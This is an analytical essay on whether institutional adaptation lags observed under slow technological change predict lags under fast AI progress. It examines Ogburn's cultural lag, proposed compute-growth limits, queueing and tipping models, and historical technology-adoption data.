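# Do Institutional Adaptation Speeds Observed Under Slow Change Predict Speeds Under Fast Change?

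## The question, and how past delays enter a rule for pacing AI

When a new technology arrives, legislatures, regulators, courts and firms have to respond by, for example, writing safety rules, settling who pays for accidents and retraining inspectors. This has usually taken them years. The adaptation lag is the time between a technology creating a need for such a response and that response working. Some of the people who want to limit how fast AI capabilities may advance, including some who wrote in 2026, use past lags to decide how fast is too fast. But those lags come from periods when technology advanced more slowly than AI does now. They may not stay the same length when technology advances faster, so a speed limit that assumes they do may be far too strict or far too loose.

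Suppose another thirty households in a town buy an electric car each year, and the council takes three years to provide each with a working charging post. The pace of change is how fast the technology alters the conditions an institution has to handle, here thirty cars a year. The adaptation lag is three years. At any moment, everyone who bought a car in the last three years is still waiting, so ninety cars have no post. This is the gap, meaning how far the technology has moved beyond what the institution can handle. When the lag is steady, the gap equals the pace multiplied by the lag.

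Now suppose purchases triple to ninety a year. If the council still needs three years, 270 cars will have no post. But the lag might shrink if a couple of hundred angry drivers push charging posts to the top of the council's agenda, or grow to five years if the only contractor in town who can connect the posts has a lengthening queue. In both cases the lag is endogenous, meaning its length depends on the pace of the change that caused it. The lag measured at thirty cars a year is therefore a less reliable guide to the lag at ninety than it seems.

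### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

The modern form of the idea that institutions lag behind technology is about a century old. *Sociology and Scientism* records that the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the phrase "cultural lag" in his book *Social Change* (1922). Ogburn distinguished material culture (machines, buildings, goods) from what he called adaptive culture, the laws, customs and policies through which people adjust to material conditions. He argued that in modern times material culture usually changes first.

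Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. Under the common law, an injured American worker had to sue and prove negligence, and nineteenth-century courts gave employers strong defences. For example, an employer owed nothing if a fellow worker had caused the injury. Workers' compensation laws, which pay the injured almost automatically, suited an economy full of dangerous machines much better. Ogburn dated the need for these laws to between 1850 and 1870 and their general adoption to about 1915, a lag of about half a century.

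Legal scholars now more often speak of the "pacing problem". The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, which grew out of a "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University. Andrew Askland's introduction describes one way the problem arises: drafters base a rule on a technology as it exists at the time, and the technology then changes so that the rule's concepts fit it less well. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) quotes a blunter version from the writer Larry Downes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Taken literally, this assumes an answer to the question about speed, because it implies that institutions change at the same rate however fast technology changes.

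### When the clock starts and stops

People use "lag" for at least three durations: the time to notice a problem, the time to decide what to do, and the time until the response works. The economist Milton Friedman drew much the same distinction for economic policy in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948). He thought good design could greatly shorten the first two. A tax system that automatically takes less in a slump works without anyone having to notice the slump, and sensible administration can make the delay before it acts negligible. But he wrote that legal or administrative reform could do little if anything to shorten the third.

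Friedman also suspected that the third duration tends to be longer when the second is shorter. A central bank can decide to buy bonds very promptly, but the effects probably take the longest to arrive. Public spending starts slowly but employs people almost as soon as it begins. He called this reasoning highly conjectural. If something like it holds for technology, a legislature that passes a law in a week may only have moved the delay to after the vote.

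Noticing and deciding also interfere with each other. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. So a government can shorten its time to decide by acting before it has properly noticed the problem, but this makes its response somewhat worse.

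The length of a lag depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen. Ogburn's half-century lag runs from a starting range of 1850 to 1870 up to 1915, which gives 45 to 65 years. Starting in 1884, when Germany had a working compensation scheme that Americans could have copied, gives 31 years. Keeping his starting range but stopping at 1885, when Alabama passed the first American statute softening the employers' defences, gives 15 to 35 years. One could also argue that the lag continued past 1915, because Ogburn himself thought the new laws paid too little and in most cases reached perhaps three-quarters of employees. His starting point was partly guesswork. He had no accident statistics for 1870, so he applied a modern death rate of about one per thousand to the 3.5 million men then in industrial work, got 3,500 deaths a year, and judged that this was enough to warrant a law. *Theoretical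 inertia in American sociology*, a study of the hypothesis and its long popularity, notes that critics attacked the concept of lag for its subjectivity.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, tries to define when the delay in responding to AI-driven robots ends. Under this definition, a response counts if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This is better than treating the first speech as the end of the delay, but it may still set the end too early, since a regulator can open a formal review and still be years away from a rule that works.

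### From a lag to a speed limit

If the gap equals pace times lag, and institutions need L years to adapt and can tolerate a gap of G, then the fastest permissible pace is G divided by L. For example, a council that needs three years to install a post and can tolerate sixty cars without one should want no more than twenty new cars a year.

People often measure the pace of AI by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and count its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Suppose institutions can tolerate a gap of one order of magnitude. A ten-year lag then permits growth of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, a five-year lag permits 0.2, and a two-year lag permits 0.5. Actual growth in early 2023 was roughly 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so on these assumptions a drastic slowdown was justified if the lag was ten years, but none was needed if it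 was two.

An early proposal of this kind appeared on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposed that humanity hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 until 2050. That is 58% a year, or a doubling about every 18 months. Nardo modeled the proposal on the 2°C climate target, a single number that people who favor different policies could all support. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, suggested the figure, and Nardo deliberately gave no specific justification for it so that people with different reasons could unite behind it.

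*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* also set yearly ceilings. The largest permitted training run was 10^24 operations in 2022, and the limit rose a hundredfold each decade after that. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 operations, was far above the limit, and OpenAI would have had to hold it back until March 2029. Nardo acknowledged that much of that delay depended on the choice of 2022 as the base year, since an earlier base would have made the limit stricter and a later one looser. With training runs growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, moving the base back to 2021 lowers every ceiling by 0.3 orders of magnitude and delays GPT-4 until the second half of 2030.

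The argument from lags came mainly in a second post five days later, *Excessive AI growth-rate yields little socio-economic benefit* (Nardo, 2023). Nardo argued that an economy can adapt to new technology only up to a maximum rate, that going faster brings risks and no extra benefit, and that AI was already going faster. Because prices are sticky, workers have contracts, and firms take years to reorganise, Nardo expected full adjustment to ChatGPT-3.5, OpenAI's chatbot released a few months before, to take five to ten years. On this view, OpenAI could have withheld GPT-4 until 2028 to 2033 without society losing anything.

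Nardo called the five to ten years a rough intuition and supported it with a list of other durations. Students spend three to six years at university. People change jobs every five to ten years, politicians come up for re-election on a similar timescale, and unfit companies can survive about as long. Big government projects take two to ten years. None of these durations measures how long anyone took to adjust to a technology. Law and custom fix the length of a degree or a term of office more or less regardless of outside events, but a large shock tends to change how long a worker stays in a job or a badly run company stays in business.

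The limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year also doesn't follow from the lag. Over five to ten years, that rate adds up to one to two orders of magnitude, so the rule lets training runs grow ten- to a hundredfold while society is still adjusting to the first model. Deriving the limit from the lag would require showing that this is the largest tolerable gap, and neither post contains such an argument. In hindsight, the assumption may have been that society can be at most one model generation behind, since GPT-4 was about 1.4 orders of magnitude above the 2022 ceiling. But a reader who accepted the five-to-ten-year lag and thought three orders of magnitude tolerable would arrive at a limit of 0.3 to 0.6.

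The argument also depends on inferring a rate from a duration. But an adjustment taking five years does not by itself limit how much adjustment can happen at once. A four-year degree, for example, takes four years whether the university enrols a hundred students or ten thousand.

The commenters pointed out a related weakness. One argued that adapting to GPT-4 would take no longer than adapting to ChatGPT-3.5 alone, because the two adjustments would run over the same years, and that firms that waited would save the money they might have spent adapting to the weaker tool. Another comment compared this to developing countries that skipped landlines. The first commenter also claimed more generally that economies normally adapt much more slowly than they could, because nobody is forced to go faster, and that emerging economies adapt several times faster because they know what they are trying to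 catch up to.

Nardo replied that a system can absorb a disturbance only if it arrives no faster than the system can adjust internally. The commenter agreed, and disputed only that each new model needs its own separate five to ten years. Nardo answered that the first countries to industrialise suffered massive shocks and would have done better if the change had taken about twice as long. Latecomers suffered too, he said, though they could copy earlier countries' solutions. Nardo guessed that ChatGPT-3.5 would lead to about 10% of labour changing jobs or tasks and GPT-4 to a further 4%, and thought it better to spread those changes over years than over three months.

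The reply has some force against the landline comparison. A latecomer can skip a stage because others have already worked out what the next one requires, and at the frontier of AI there is nobody to copy. The reply is much weaker against the point that pressure can make people adapt faster. If most of the five to ten years is slack that firms leave in because nothing obliges them to hurry, the figure describes how they behave without pressure.

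Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, compared with the 0.2 Nardo proposed. With a fixed lag of five to ten years, the gap would be 3.5 to 7 orders of magnitude. Growth could also become much faster. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of about six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. Under Nardo's ceiling, that much growth would take thirty years.

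The technology also spread faster than at least one commenter in the thread had forecast. The commenter expected that even a much better model would need years, possibly decades, to enter the economy in a way the average American could perceive. Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that people had taken them up faster than the personal computer. This is weaker evidence about adaptation lags than it might seem, because people can use a tool for years before their schools, courts and employers have rules for it that work.

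### Does pressure shorten lags or lengthen them?

Few past cases come near AI's present pace. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* compares an earlier estimate of fourfold annual growth in training compute with the peak growth of mobile phone adoption (twofold a year), solar capacity (1.5-fold) and human genome sequencing (3.3-fold). The comparison is loose because these rates measure quite different things, but it suggests that applying historical lags to AI means extrapolating to faster change than the lags were observed under.

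There are two opposed views of how institutions adapt under fast change. One is that pressure shortens lags. Institutions are slow mostly because little forces them to be faster, and when a problem grows quickly enough, people notice it sooner, drop other business and accept rougher solutions. The other is that pressure overwhelms institutions, because the same officials face more problems at once, with rules that go out of date faster, and fall further behind. The publisher's summary of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* takes the second view, describing oversight as "bogged down and slower" while science and technology sped up, and the book's foreword warns that the lag could grow exponentially. Ogburn's account combines the two views. He expected lags to accumulate as inventions came faster, and thought there might eventually be so many that people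 would clear them wholesale, which he said was probably the right sense of the word "revolution".

Simple models can generate either pattern, and the difference matters a good deal for a speed limit. Suppose a planner sees institutions adapting with a five-year lag while training compute grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The planner thinks a gap of two orders of magnitude is tolerable, divides that by the five-year lag, and lets the pace double to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If the lag stays at five years, the gap is two, as planned. If pressure halves the lag, the gap is only one, and the limit could have been looser. If pressure doubles the lag, the gap is four, twice what the planner meant to allow.

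## Formal models: why slow-change data cannot settle the matter

A hypothetical safety agency writes rules for new kinds of machine. Inventors bring out one new kind a year, and each gets a working rule eight years after it goes on sale. Then inventors start bringing out ten a year. We can't predict from the eight-year record how long the new rules will take, because several quite different agencies could have produced that record.

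### One record, three forecasts

Let r be the pace of change, measured in new kinds of machine per year. The gap is the number of kinds on sale without a working rule. The agency deals with the oldest of these first.

Suppose the agency clears a constant share of its backlog each year, 1/T. The backlog settles when the number of machines cleared each year equals the number arriving, r. The gap is then rT, and each machine waits T years. If the agency clears an eighth of its backlog a year, the backlog settles at eight when one machine arrives a year and at 80 when ten do, but the wait is eight years in both cases. This fixed-lag response is a less pessimistic assumption than it sounds, because it requires the agency to write ten times as many rules a year when machines arrive ten times as fast.

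A different agency does nothing until the gap reaches some size S, then takes e years to produce rules for everything on sale. This is a threshold response, and economists have studied something like it in how firms change their prices. The machine that has waited longest gets its rule after S/r + e years. With S at six and e at two, one new machine a year again gives a lag of eight years, six for the backlog to build up and two to produce the rules. At ten a year, the backlog builds up in 0.6 years and the lag falls by about two-thirds, to 2.6 years, but the gap at its widest still grows from eight machines to 26.

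Finally, suppose an agency behaves like the fixed-lag one but cannot write more than v rules a year. With T at eight and v at two, it keeps up with one new machine a year, and the lag is eight years. At ten a year, it gets through only a fifth of a year's machines each year, so the lag grows by 0.8 years every year. In general, once r exceeds v, the lag grows indefinitely by 1 − v/r years per year. The wait grows faster for inventors, because a machine that goes on sale a year later than another waits four years longer.

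| Response | Lag | At pace 1 | At pace 10 | Gap at pace 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | T | 8 years | 8 years | 80 |
| Threshold | S/r + e | 8 years | 2.6 years | 26 at its widest |
| Capacity limit | T while r is at most v, then growing by 1 − v/r a year | 8 years | grows by 0.8 years a year | grows by 8 a year |

A century of further lags recorded at one machine a year would not help anyone choose between these forecasts.

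The first few years at the faster pace can also mislead. Suppose the pace jumps overnight from one to ten, and a machine goes on sale that day. The threshold agency, if it has just cleared its backlog, produces a rule for the machine after 2.6 years. The fixed-lag agency takes 3.1 years, because the growing backlog raises its output while only eight older machines are ahead in the queue. The capacity-limited agency takes 4.2 years. All three therefore appear to have sped up under pressure. But the fixed-lag agency's lag then drifts back towards eight years, while the capacity-limited agency's lag passes eight years about nine years after the jump and keeps growing. Someone who checked after four or five years would correctly find shorter lags, but a forecast that they would stay short would be wrong for two of the three agencies.

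### When the backlog slows the work

The capacity-limited agency at least keeps writing two rules a year, but its output could fall below that. Unregulated machines cause accidents, lawsuits and complaints, which may take up the rule-writers' time. In that case, output rises with the backlog at first but falls once the backlog is large.

The mathematics of this case comes from climate science. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes rate-dependent, or rate-induced, tipping. A system has a state it would settle into if conditions stopped changing. As conditions change, that state moves, and the system follows with a lag. If the state moves too fast, the system can no longer follow it. This can happen without conditions crossing any dangerous level, so the same total change can be harmless if it comes slowly but disastrous if it comes quickly.

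In their simplest version, the system closes a constant share of the gap and stops keeping up once the gap exceeds a fixed distance R. Since the gap at pace r is rT, the critical pace is R/T. This is the earlier calculation of a speed limit from a lag, with R as the tolerable gap. In another of their examples, the pull back towards the resting state weakens as the system moves away from it.

That second example fits the distracted agency. Let its yearly output be g/6 × (1 − g/32), where g is the backlog. At one new machine a year, output matches arrivals when the backlog is eight, so the lag is once again eight years. But output peaks at 1.33 rules a year, when the backlog is 16, so above 1.33 new machines a year the agency has no steady lag.

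The lag gives some warning, lengthening from eight years at a pace of 1 to about nine at 1.2 and twelve at the critical pace. But an analyst who had seen only small backlogs would probably overestimate the critical pace. When the backlog is small, the agency clears about a sixth of it each year. If that fraction held up to a backlog of 32, where output actually stops, the critical pace would be 5.3, four times the true figure. Ashwin and colleagues noted that their simple version overestimates the critical rate for this reason.

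Returning to the old pace of one machine a year may not help either. At that pace, output also matches arrivals at a backlog of 24, but this balance is unstable. With more than 24 machines waiting, the agency writes less than one rule a year, so the backlog keeps growing. If the pace jumps to ten machines a year, the backlog passes 24 in under two years. Once the pace slowed again, a capacity-limited agency could work off its backlog, but this one would need outside help.

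It is unclear whether any real institution works like this. *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023) suggests that political systems might, since opinion on social networks moves much faster than bureaucracies do, and policies that try to track opinion could fail to keep up. This is a conjecture, and the paper does not measure a critical pace. Evolutionary biology has a better-developed parallel. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, review models of populations that evolve to follow a changing environment. Each population has a maximum rate of change that it can survive. In some models, natural selection grows stronger as the mismatch between the population and its environment increases. In others, selection does not strengthen enough, and past a certain point the mismatch grows until the population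 dies out. The outcome therefore depends on how the population responds at large mismatches, which it never experiences in a slowly changing environment.

### Delays below the capacity limit

The capacity-limited agency had no trouble as long as fewer than two machines a year arrived, but only because they arrived evenly. Work usually comes in bursts. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one office handles them one at a time, the work on each takes a randomly varying time, and nobody gives up waiting. The mean time from a case's arrival to its completion is then

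1 / (capacity − arrivals).

Suppose an office can complete ten cases a month. If five arrive each month, a case takes 0.2 months on average, or about six days. If nine arrive, it takes a month, and if 9.9 arrive, it takes ten months. At all three rates the office has enough capacity in the long run, but it can't use a quiet week to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. Busy weeks leave a backlog, and as arrivals increase, the office has fewer quiet weeks in which to clear it.

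Suppose an analyst has watched this office while arrivals rose from one case a month to five. The mean time rose by less than three days, so workload appears to have little effect. If arrivals then roughly double to 9.9 a month, the mean time rises fiftyfold, to ten months. The formula also implies that, with 9.9 cases arriving, hiring enough staff to complete eleven a month instead of ten would cut the mean time to less than one month. The same increase in capacity would have very little effect if arrivals were far below the limit.

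### Decisions that change with the pace

So far each agency has followed its formula whatever happens, but an eight-year lag depends partly on how many people officials decide to hire, which machines they choose to examine first and how large a backlog they tolerate. They have made these decisions to suit a rate of one new machine a year.

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) gave the general form of this argument, which economists now call the Lucas critique. Government advisers were estimating equations from past data and using them to simulate untried policies. Lucas pointed out that the equations summarised the choices people had made given their expectations, and that a new policy would change those expectations. An equation could be exactly right before the change and wrong after it, and more data from before the change would not fix this.

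One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms that think the credit is permanent can wait, but firms that expect it to end soon buy now. With the cost of capital at 14% and depreciation at 15%, Lucas calculated that a credit that governments offer often but never for long has about seven times the effect of one that firms expect to be permanent. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. So an estimate based on one kind of credit could be badly wrong for another, even with the same firms and machines.

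In Lucas's model of inflation, sellers produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because each seller mistakes part of the general rise for a rise in the price of his own goods. While average inflation stays the same, higher inflation consistently goes with higher output in the data. But if a government permanently raises inflation to get more output, sellers come to expect it, the relationship stops holding, and the government doesn't get the extra output.

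Lucas thought some relationships would hold when policy changed. He considered short-term forecasts mostly good, because people usually adapt slowly and forecasters keep re-estimating their equations from recent data. He saw exceptions, such as an openly temporary tax, which changes behaviour at once. He also thought economists had some hope of predicting the response to a new rule if the people affected knew and understood it, and if past data showed how behaviour varied from one rule to another. He expected quantities that reflect technical possibilities, such as how well goods can be stored, to be reasonably stable.

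This suggests treating the two parts of the threshold agency's lag differently. If testing a machine takes two years because parts need two years to wear out, it will probably take as long at the faster pace. The six years of waiting are a choice, so they probably won't carry over. An agency that expected ten machines a year and still wanted no more than eight to go on sale before the rules were ready would have to start writing them 1.2 years before the first machine went on sale. Or its officials might get used to large backlogs and wait for 60 machines instead of six. The Lucas critique is a reason to expect the old figure to change, but it doesn't show whether the figure will rise or fall. It also applies less where officials follow a fixed routine regardless of what they expect, as a court does when a statute sets its deadlines.

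### What it costs to go faster

The threshold agency could also try to shorten the two years it spends writing rules. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, asked why firms can't quickly copy a rival's reputation, skills or know-how. One of their answers was time compression diseconomies, meaning that other resources are a poor substitute for time. Students may not learn as much in a one-year MBA as in a two-year one, even with every other input doubled. A firm that spends steadily on research learns more than one that spends at twice the rate for half as long.

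If extra spending brings diminishing returns, doing the same job in half the time costs more in total, but how much more depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose progress per year grows with the square root of spending per year. Halving the time means doubling yearly progress, which takes four times the yearly spending for half as long, so the total cost doubles. If progress grows only with the cube root of spending, the agency needs eight times the yearly spending, and the total cost quadruples. The total cost more than doubles whenever progress grows more slowly than the square root of spending.

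An agency with a fixed budget may instead work faster by lowering quality. It can publish in one year rules that normally take two, then spend several years correcting them. The time to publication halves, but the quality-adjusted lag, which runs until the rules meet the normal standard, may not fall.

These diseconomies are probably less common than management theorists have assumed. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated how cost varied with time in 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010. Going faster would have raised the cost of only 12% of the projects and lowered it for about 88%. Across all the projects, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million on average. This is some support for the commenter on Nardo's proposal who thought economies adapt more slowly than they could because nobody forces them to hurry. But a saving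 from finishing a month early doesn't imply a saving from finishing in half the time. An organisation with slack can speed up cheaply until the slack runs out, after which the costs that Dierickx and Cool described may well appear.

### A model of AI and retraining

*Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper by the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, applies this kind of reasoning to AI by modelling workers who lose their jobs to automation. In its main example, AI eventually takes over the jobs of 35% of workers, and the speed of adoption changes only how closely the losses bunch together. Annual losses peak at about 1.3% of the workforce after 20 years if adoption is slow, and at almost 9% after three years if it is fast.

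Workers who lose their jobs start retraining for work that AI can't do. Some succeed, and others give up and leave the labour force for good. In the long run, 93% of the working-age population is in the labour force under slow adoption and 85% under fast adoption, even though AI takes over exactly the same jobs in both cases. Fast adoption initially lowers pay in the remaining jobs more sharply, because many retrained workers enter them at once. After about 33 years, pay is higher than under slow adoption, because so many workers gave up retraining. Judged only by long-run wages, fast adoption would therefore look better.

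Levy Yeyati describes this as fast adoption overwhelming a retraining pipeline of finite capacity, but his equations don't cap the number of training places. In the main example, retraining workers succeed at a rate of 20% a year regardless of how many others are waiting, so doubling the queue doubles the number of graduates. In the terms used above, retraining is a fixed-lag response with no ceiling.

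In the model, fast adoption does damage by raising the rate at which workers give up. That rate rises when many newcomers arrive relative to the number completing their retraining, and when wages in the remaining jobs fall. If the rate were constant, speed would not affect how many workers left. For example, if displaced workers had a 5% chance of giving up and a 20% chance of succeeding each year, one in five would eventually leave, or 7% of the workforce, whether adoption was fast or slow. The paper's appendix contains the formula behind this calculation, though Levy Yeyati uses it only to help set the model's parameters.

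His measure of congestion is also a little strange. It divides the number of newcomers by the number completing retraining, and because completions rise with the length of the queue, a longer queue lowers measured congestion. A model with a fixed number of training places would support the conclusion better. Faster job losses would then lengthen the wait, and more workers would give up before retraining, even if the yearly rate of giving up stayed constant.

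Several other assumptions have the same effect. The model assumes that nobody who leaves the labour force returns and that the amount of work AI can't do stays fixed. The main version also leaves out the rise in demand for that work as AI raises output. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this omission exaggerates the fall in wages, and therefore the case for slowing down. In an extension where new kinds of work appear quickly and in large enough numbers, the wage effect disappears, but workers still give up because of congestion.

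He also calculates that the best speed of adoption is 0.36, on a scale where slow adoption is 0.15 and fast adoption is 1. This is well below the 0.90 he uses to illustrate what the market would choose. The figure depends on his counting a year of permanent exit as five times worse than a year of unemployment. If the two were equally bad, the best speed might be no lower than the market's. His conclusion that better retraining raises the best speed, so that a government with good institutions can allow faster adoption, is probably more robust.

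UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The push to reskill workers displaced by AI could backfire* (2026) challenges even that. It describes a model by Seyed Morteza Emadi, a professor of operations management, in which extra retraining capacity can speed up automation. As workers leave to retrain, those still doing the old job become scarce and expensive, so firms automate sooner. This happens only if the displaced workers all need the same retraining, the technology is advanced enough that a small rise in wages leads firms to automate, and the old job already has too few workers. Under these conditions, the pace of change and the institution's response affect each other.

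An institution's performance can also change while its capacity stays the same. In a follow-up paper, *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), Levy Yeyati assumes that older workers complete retraining less often and give up more readily, so the same retraining system produces worse results as the workforce ages. A lag measured on one generation of workers may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the pace of change is the same.

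### What to measure

These models can't establish which response a particular legislature or regulator follows. They are more useful for working out which observations would help.

Slow-change data can contain clues about which model fits an agency, provided that someone recorded more than the lag. The most informative clue is probably how output varies with backlog. If an agency's backlog has gone up and down over the years, one can check whether it completed more work when more was waiting. Output that rises in proportion to the backlog suggests a fixed lag, output that levels off suggests a capacity limit, and output that falls suggests the agency could tip. A threshold agency's backlog builds up for years and then vanishes, while a fixed-lag agency's stays roughly level.

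It also helps to observe the same institution at different paces of change, provided the paces are far enough apart. At two machines a year, the threshold agency's lag would be five years instead of eight, which is easy to notice. The fixed-lag and capacity-limited agencies would both still take eight years, and their lags would differ from each other only above two machines a year.

A total lag is less useful than its parts because, as Friedman argued, some parts are much easier to shorten than others. Liu separates the delays in noticing a change, in the institution's response, and in dealing with who gains and who loses. Liu recommends reading each delay alongside measures of the response's coverage and the institution's capacity. Records of cost and later corrections would show whether a faster response was as good as a slow one.

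The pace of change also needs measuring, because the calculations above all assume that it is steady or jumps once, and the pace of AI progress may keep rising. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out when AI progress would accelerate by itself, without any growth in computing power or research staff. They found that each extra point on a capability index combining many benchmarks would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9%, and they thought it was increasing. If the pace of change keeps rising, it will eventually exceed any fixed limit on an institution's capacity, however large the present margin.

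Real institutions may also switch from one response to another as the pace rises. Suppose the threshold agency can issue at most five rules a year. When the pace doubles from one machine a year to two, its lag falls from eight years to five, as the threshold formula predicts. At ten machines a year, its lag would grow by half a year every year, but an analyst extrapolating from the slower paces might forecast a lag of 2.6 years.

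## Historical records: have lags shortened as technology sped up?

The longest series of measured lags covers how soon countries began using new technologies, and those lags have shortened considerably. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, including steamships, railways, electricity, cars and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. An earlier version, Comin and Hobijn (2008), used data for 1820 to 2003 and put the average at 47 years and the median at 35. In that version, a technology invented ten years later than another had an adoption lag 4.3 years shorter. The trend was almost as steep before 1950 as after it, so computers can't fully explain it.

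This adoption lag runs from a technology's invention to its use in a country. An adaptation lag starts later, when use creates a need to respond. The two are related, since a firm that adopts electricity has to retrain people and rearrange its factory. But for a regulator, a shorter adoption lag may just mean that the need arises sooner. A government whose citizens got steamships a century after the first patent could copy other countries' safety rules, while governments had much less to copy when the internet arrived six years after its invention.

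### How to date an adoption nobody recorded

No record gives the year Nigeria adopted the steamship, so Comin and Hobijn inferred such dates from yearly figures on how much of a technology a country used, such as the tonnage of its steam and motor ships. In their model, the first improved versions of a technology that a country adopts add a lot to its use, and later versions add less. After adjustment for national income and a steady trend, the logarithm of use in year t rises in proportion to ln(t − T), where T is the year of adoption. The slope of this curve is proportional to 1/(t − T), so it is five times as steep ten years after adoption as it is after fifty. A country whose curve is still steep therefore probably adopted the technology recently.

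They first fitted the curve to American data, which they trusted most, and then found the T that best fitted each of the other countries. For ships, T was 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Counting from an American steamboat patent of 1788, the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years.

For nearly a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, the method gave the implausible result that adoption began more than ten years before the technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped these and the imprecise estimates, which left 836. Among those, differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, compared with 18% for differences between countries.

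The choice of technologies in the sample matters a great deal. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies. They report an average lag of 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000, though the only two from after 2000 in their table, 3G and 4G mobile networks, have average lags of seven and two years. Some fairly recent technologies were slow. Solar power took 56 years on average from the first silicon cell in 1954, while kidney transplants, which they also date to 1954, took 14.

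Electric cars took an estimated 37 years to be adopted, counting from a General Motors prototype of 1973. Americans were already buying electric cars in the 1890s, and counting from then would add about eighty years. The 37 years end in 2010, the first year of the electric car data, so the estimate may reflect when record-keeping began more than when people adopted the cars.

Part of the downward trend arises because the data end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 can't show a lag of more than twenty years, while one invented in 1788 can show a lag of two centuries. Comin and Hobijn also required more than ten yearly observations, so their internet sample would exclude a country that first went online in 1998. These limits exaggerate how fast the newest technologies spread, but they seem unlikely to account for the whole decline, because lags had already shortened among technologies that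 were all more than a century old.

Even at face value, the improvement is slow. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found that lags were about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology appeared. At that rate, they halve every 65 years and shrink by about a tenth in a decade. Someone setting a limit on AI progress for the next ten years could ignore that tenth without much harm, given how uncertain the lag already is.

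### Arrival and depth of use

A country can adopt a technology early and still use very little of it. Comin and Mestieri estimated arrival and use separately for 25 technologies across 139 countries. Late arrival shifts a country's adoption curve sideways, and light use shifts it down. For personal computers, about four-fifths of countries had lags between 11 and 17 years, so computers reached these countries within about six years of each other. But the average country then used computers only about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, relative to its income.

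Over two centuries, adoption lags fell faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones, so arrival dates converged. But intensity of use diverged, falling in non-Western countries relative to Western ones by about 0.5% for each year later that a technology appeared. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier study by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology did converge, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925. Perhaps poorer countries now catch up faster than they used to but stop further below the level of richer ones.

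Fink and colleagues found signs that the gap in use is closing for mobile networks, with developing countries at 135% of the level in advanced countries for 4G. However, their data for these networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it, which is closer to measuring the technology's arrival than its depth of use.

For institutions, depth of adoption is usually harder to achieve. A country with only forty cars hardly needs a traffic code, and even where a code exists, there may be nobody to enforce it.

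### Five American responses

Dated laws give a more direct measure of how long governments took to respond. The table below lists five American cases, each with the dates people usually cite and another start date that is about as easy to defend.

| Technology | Usual start | Response | Lag | Another start | Lag from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | First atomic bombs, 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 1 year | Discovery of fission, 1938 | 8 years |
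| Recombinant DNA | First gene-splicing experiments of the modern kind, 1973 | National Institutes of Health guidelines, 1976 | 3 years | Scientists' public call for a pause, 1974 | 2 years |
| Broadcast radio | First commercial station, 1920 | Radio Act, 1927 | 7 years | Court ruling that undid the old licensing system, 1926 | 1 year |
| Aviation | Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 23 years | Regular airmail, 1918 | 8 years |
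| Car safety | Daimler's petrol vehicle, 1885 | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 1966 | 81 years | Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, 1965 | 1 year |

Counting from the usual dates, nuclear energy got the fastest response and car safety the slowest, taking about eighty times as long. Counting from the other dates, nuclear energy ties with aviation for the slowest, and Congress acted on car safety in about a year. Both sets of dates are valid, but counting from invention includes years when hardly anyone used the technology, and counting from a scandal or court ruling leaves out years when people were already being hurt.

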